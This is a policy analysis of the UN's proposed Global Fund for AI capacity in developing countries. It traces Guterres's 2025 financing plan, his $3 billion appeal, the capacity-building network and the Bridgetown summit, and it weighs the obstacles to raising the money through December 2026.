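The AI fund would use ordinary grants, which let a country plan ahead, and performance-based grants, which release money as the country reaches agreed targets. Guterres took the second method from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002. That is about $2.8 billion a year, so the upper estimate for the AI fund equals roughly 13 months of that fund's average spending.

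The Global Fund has national committees, independent experts who review proposals, and an inspector general who investigates how recipients use the money. An AI version might make a first payment for a national plan, a second when a computing centre opens, and a third when a certain number of people have completed training.

AI capacity is harder to measure than HIV treatment. A clinic can count the patients it treats, but counting AI strategies or trained engineers is less informative, because a government may not carry out its strategy and the engineers may emigrate. Guterres cited a German training programme in which over 87 per cent of graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The graduates were individual officials, and without a comparison group the figure does not show how many of the strategies would have gone ahead anyway.

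Paying for results can also exclude the countries that most need help, because a tier 0 government may be unable to buy the computers first and claim the money later. The fund would need to pay for the early work in advance and attach conditions to later instalments, but money paid in advance is harder to recover if a project fails.

### What changed from the 2024 recommendation

The Advisory Body wanted one fund to collect both money and in-kind contributions. Guterres moved the in-kind contributions to a separate matching mechanism. A country would ask for something it needed, such as computing credits or a training course, and the mechanism would look for a company willing to provide it at cost or below the market price.

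Separating the two makes the fund's accounts easier to trust, because nobody would have to put a price on donated computing time. But Guterres wrote that companies would receive "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in exchange, which makes this more a commercial deal than a gift. A country that accepts it may find it expensive to change supplier later.

He also added a coordination platform for organisations that already finance AI projects. They would meet every quarter to compare their plans, agree on common ways to measure results and look for projects to finance together. The platform would not distribute money, and each funder would keep control of its own budget. It would be much easier to set up than the fund and could operate without it, so it would be useful even if the fund failed. But it would also let governments appear to have acted on the recommendation with little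 effort.

The plan kept shared computing and data sets, largely unchanged, from the Advisory Body's list of five uses for the fund. The repository of models and data became mainly a repository of examples of how others have applied AI.

Guterres's report cut the safety-testing and governance tools more than any other part of the Advisory Body's proposal. The Advisory Body had proposed sandboxes for developers and ready-made safety tests. The report omits the tests and mentions sandboxes only in describing the German training programme, where officials design "regulatory sandbox frameworks". These frameworks are rules for letting companies try products under a regulator's supervision, and do not give developers a place to test models.

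Guterres kept training for regulators and mentioned the technical conditions for "safe experimentation" without specifying them. But the Advisory Body had proposed offering safety testing together with compute, which was its best answer to critics who wanted the UN to put safeguards in place before expanding access. Under the 2025 plan, a country could reach tier 1 with a computing centre, a national strategy and trained officials, but no tools for testing the models it used.

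## The search for money and support, late 2025 to December 2026

Guterres submitted his financing plan in July 2025. In the following months, the General Assembly passed three resolutions that touched on AI capacity in poorer countries, but none of them set up the fund or asked anyone to pay into it.

The earliest document, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created two bodies on 26 August that the Advisory Body had recommended alongside the fund: a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI once a year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups. The Assembly told Guterres to staff both "within existing resources". It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to support the two bodies with voluntary contributions, for example by paying for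 delegates from developing countries to travel, but it did not encourage contributions to a fund.

Nevertheless, in a speech launching the Global Dialogue a month later, Guterres promised to "soon begin consultations" with governments and possible funders on establishing a fund.

The UN General Assembly addressed his financing plan on 15 December in its resolution *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025). The resolution "takes note" of the plan, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval in UN usage. The next paragraph emphasises the importance of more investment in AI capacity-building, particularly from companies and philanthropies, and of using existing UN mechanisms. Elsewhere, the resolution invites governments, foundations and companies to give money to the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, a small UN body, which suggests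 that the Assembly chose not to make a similar request for the AI fund.

Two days later, governments finished their review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part UN summit of 2003 and 2005 on spreading digital technology. They adopted the *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) without a vote. In its section on AI, they encouraged partnerships and asked UN agencies to map their training programmes and fill the gaps, partly through a fellowship for government officials. They also invited the International Telecommunication Union to set up a task force on paying for digital development in general, again within existing resources. The task force will report in 2027.

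The negotiations followed much the same lines as those on the Global Digital Compact. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), the G77 wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity and technology transfer, while the European Union and others wanted to stay consistent with what the compact had settled. The outcome was closer to the second position. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some governments feared even the mapping exercise and the fellowship would duplicate existing work. A new fund would have faced the same objection and cost much more.

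### The $3 billion appeal

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres put a single figure on the fund for the first time. He called for $3 billion to give developing countries basic capacity in skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). This was the top of the range in his 2025 plan. He did not divide the sum among the four purposes or say how many countries it would cover.

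He said he was making the call "encouraged by the General Assembly". The three resolutions of 2025 did not endorse the fund. The closest they came was the neutral note of 15 December and the general remark about investment that follows it. He may have meant only that the Assembly's interest in the subject encouraged him, since it had asked him for financing options. But a potential donor who heard the speech could easily have thought governments had agreed to more than they had.

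Guterres also said that $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of "a single tech company". That is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. The sum was equal to 0.5 per cent of Amazon's revenue for 2024 (about $638 billion), 0.8 per cent of Apple's for its 2024 financial year ($391 billion) and 1.2 per cent of Microsoft's ($245 billion).

The comparison shows that the largest companies could afford the fund, but it gives them little reason to pay. Guterres argued that wider use of AI would benefit everyone, "including the businesses building AI". This is probably right for the industry as a whole, but the argument is weaker for a single company, because people who learn to use AI through the fund may become customers of a competitor that gave nothing. A company could largely avoid this problem by donating computing time on its own cloud.

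UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported the appeal but mentioned no pledges. Guterres named no donor when he raised the fund again in two speeches in July, although a first contribution would have been his best argument to other donors.

### A network of existing centres

The capacity development network, which the Advisory Body had proposed as a partner to the fund, progressed much faster. It is now called the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Mehdi Snene, a UN adviser, told a session at the New Delhi summit that the network began with a call from Saudi Arabia and Kenya during a General Assembly meeting. Abdurrahman Habib, who leads a UNESCO centre in Saudi Arabia, said that the first gathering was not part of any official programme.

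By the time of that session, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Six were in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others were Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. By July the number had passed 20.

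A network like this is easier to start than a fund because its members already exist. A government joins by naming a university or institute, which keeps its own staff, budget and rules. Nobody has to agree on how to divide board votes or which country should receive money first. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to the others, according to the summary Digital Watch published with the transcript.

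Some of these services were running before the network began. The Women Elevate programme at Habib's centre aims to train 25,000 women in AI over three years, and 6,000 had finished in the past year. India offers officials from other countries about 10,000 fully funded training places a year in almost 400 courses, a few of them on AI. The network can direct more people to such courses without raising money of its own.

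The network will find computing power harder to share than training. Adding a student to an online course costs very little, but when a centre gives a foreign team an hour on its cluster, its own researchers lose that hour. Without money to buy more machines or pay for the time, the network is likely to become mainly a way of sharing training and advice, which is less than the Advisory Body wanted.

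The network also began with countries that have something to offer. Six of the first 14 are among the 92 vulnerable states that Guterres's plan was most concerned with: Ethiopia, Guinea, Kazakhstan, Rwanda, Senegal, and Trinidad and Tobago. The members are preparing blueprints to help countries without a centre build one, but a country that follows a blueprint still needs money for a building, equipment and salaries, which the fund was supposed to provide.

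### From Geneva to Bridgetown

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The whole fund would equal about 0.6 per cent of that private investment, on his figures. He asked governments to "back the Fund" and said he would "shortly submit" recommendations for it to the General Assembly.

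Governments had therefore been asked to support a fund before they had seen its terms. Guterres had announced consultations ten months earlier, and he did not describe their results.

The Dialogue had no power to make funding decisions. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the summary by the two co-chairs notes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Delegations from 163 countries attended, but the summary does not commit anyone to provide money.

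Guterres repeated his promise at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) said he would "soon" put forward recommendations and asked his hosts for their full support for the fund and the network. China had already nominated a centre to the network. It is also an obvious candidate to pay into the fund, since it presents itself as a champion of AI capacity in developing countries and led the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. But China also has its own projects, and may prefer to spend through those if it wants credit for its generosity.

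By September, Guterres was talking mostly about safety. At a press conference before the General Assembly's annual high-level week, he warned that AI was developing faster than people's understanding of the risks. Xinhua's report on the press conference, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), does not mention the fund.

The UN did launch a blueprint for national AI strategies that month, which is useful to poorer countries. The launch is listed in the programme for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. The blueprint is an online tool and method that governments can use to get from a first mandate to an adopted strategy with costs attached. Lesotho was the first country to use it, starting with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. A national strategy is one part of the minimum capacity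 that Guterres described in 2025, and the cheapest. Lesotho will still have to find the money to carry out its strategy.

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November, seemed a better opportunity to raise money. The organisers planned no negotiated agreement but expected pledges, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that many countries could not build AI or test models that others had built. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

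Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that the summit issued a "Call to Action" urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

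The regional pools resemble the shared computing centres that the Advisory Body proposed in 2024. They could become the fund's first project, or they could replace the fund, because a development bank and a few governments could pay for a Caribbean or West African pool without a global board. A regional pool would be easier to explain to donors, who could see the machines they had paid for. But regions with rich neighbours or popular causes would probably get one first.

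Safety testing also returned to the discussion. In a brief on capacity-building published the day before the summit, the scientific panel highlighted the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A health chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language its developers never tested. The panel's findings are a good reason to restore the ready-made tests that Guterres left out of his 2025 plan, especially since testing a model costs much less than training one.

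### The fund in early December 2026

The fund appears to have had no donor, host organisation or bank account by early December. After the Bridgetown summit, a UN News story, republished by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". It is unclear whether he had by then sent the General Assembly the recommendations he promised in July.

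The fund's name still varied, which suggests that it had no founding documents. Guterres called it the Global Fund for AI Capacity Development in September 2025, the Global Fund on AI in New Delhi and the Global Fund for AI in Geneva. UN News called it the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building in November 2026.

Some commentators have made the fund sound more established than it was. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the network among several initiatives that Guterres "announced" in Geneva. At the time, the network had more than 20 nominated centres, while the fund was only a promise to make recommendations.

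### Obstacles to raising the money

The United States is the hardest government to win over. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. According to RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, the American delegation also criticised the outcome of the information society review in December for promoting what it called "divisive social themes" such as climate change and diversity.

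The US government could in principle accept a fund that pays for computers and training without giving up its position, because the fund would not govern anyone. It sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown and has not withdrawn from the discussion. The fund also doesn't need American approval, because contributions are voluntary. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) reports that the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2. A UN project on AI can therefore go ahead without unanimity. But governments can vote for a project without paying for it, and most of the companies rich enough to fill the fund are American. They may hesitate to give large sums to a UN body while their own government is hostile to the UN's role in AI.

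Other governments have less to give than they did when the Advisory Body made its recommendation. The OECD, which collects figures on development aid, projected in 2025 that aid would fall by 9 to 17 per cent that year. Even if donors paid the full $3 billion in two years, the annual cost would be only about 0.7 per cent of the $212 billion in aid that the OECD counted for 2024. But a minister who has just cut a vaccination programme would have to justify starting an AI programme.

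The UN can't easily pay to start the fund either. The Assembly gave no new budget even to the scientific panel and the Dialogue, which it had created itself. Donations would finance the fund once it was running, but someone has to draft its rules, find a host and hire the first staff before any arrive. A foundation could cover this work for a few million dollars, which may be a more realistic first request than $3 billion.

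Another concern is that the money would end up with the companies that already dominate AI. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wrote that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. They asked governments to invest in "global public compute" and to deal with corporate impunity. They did not discuss the fund, but their argument applies to it because Guterres's 2025 plan relied partly on rented cloud computing. On the coalitions' figures, most of the rent would go to those same corporations. The regional pools proposed in Bridgetown would address this concern better, provided that public bodies owned the machines.

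The two coalitions also want AI cooperation to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from climate negotiations, where it means that all countries share a duty but those with more responsibility and means must do more. Applying it to the fund would make contributions from rich countries closer to an obligation, and the money more reliable. But governments insisted on voluntary options in 2024, and nothing they agreed in 2025 suggests they have changed their minds.

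Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He convened the Advisory Body, wrote the financing plan and made the appeal in New Delhi. No government has championed the fund as Saudi Arabia and Kenya championed the network. The UN already counts the General Assembly's request as completed, and his successor will have no instruction to do more.

The next opportunities to win support for the fund come in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, and its co-chairs will lead talks between governments on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins that September. Governments, which three years earlier asked for a list of ways to pay for a fund, could use the review to request the fund itself.
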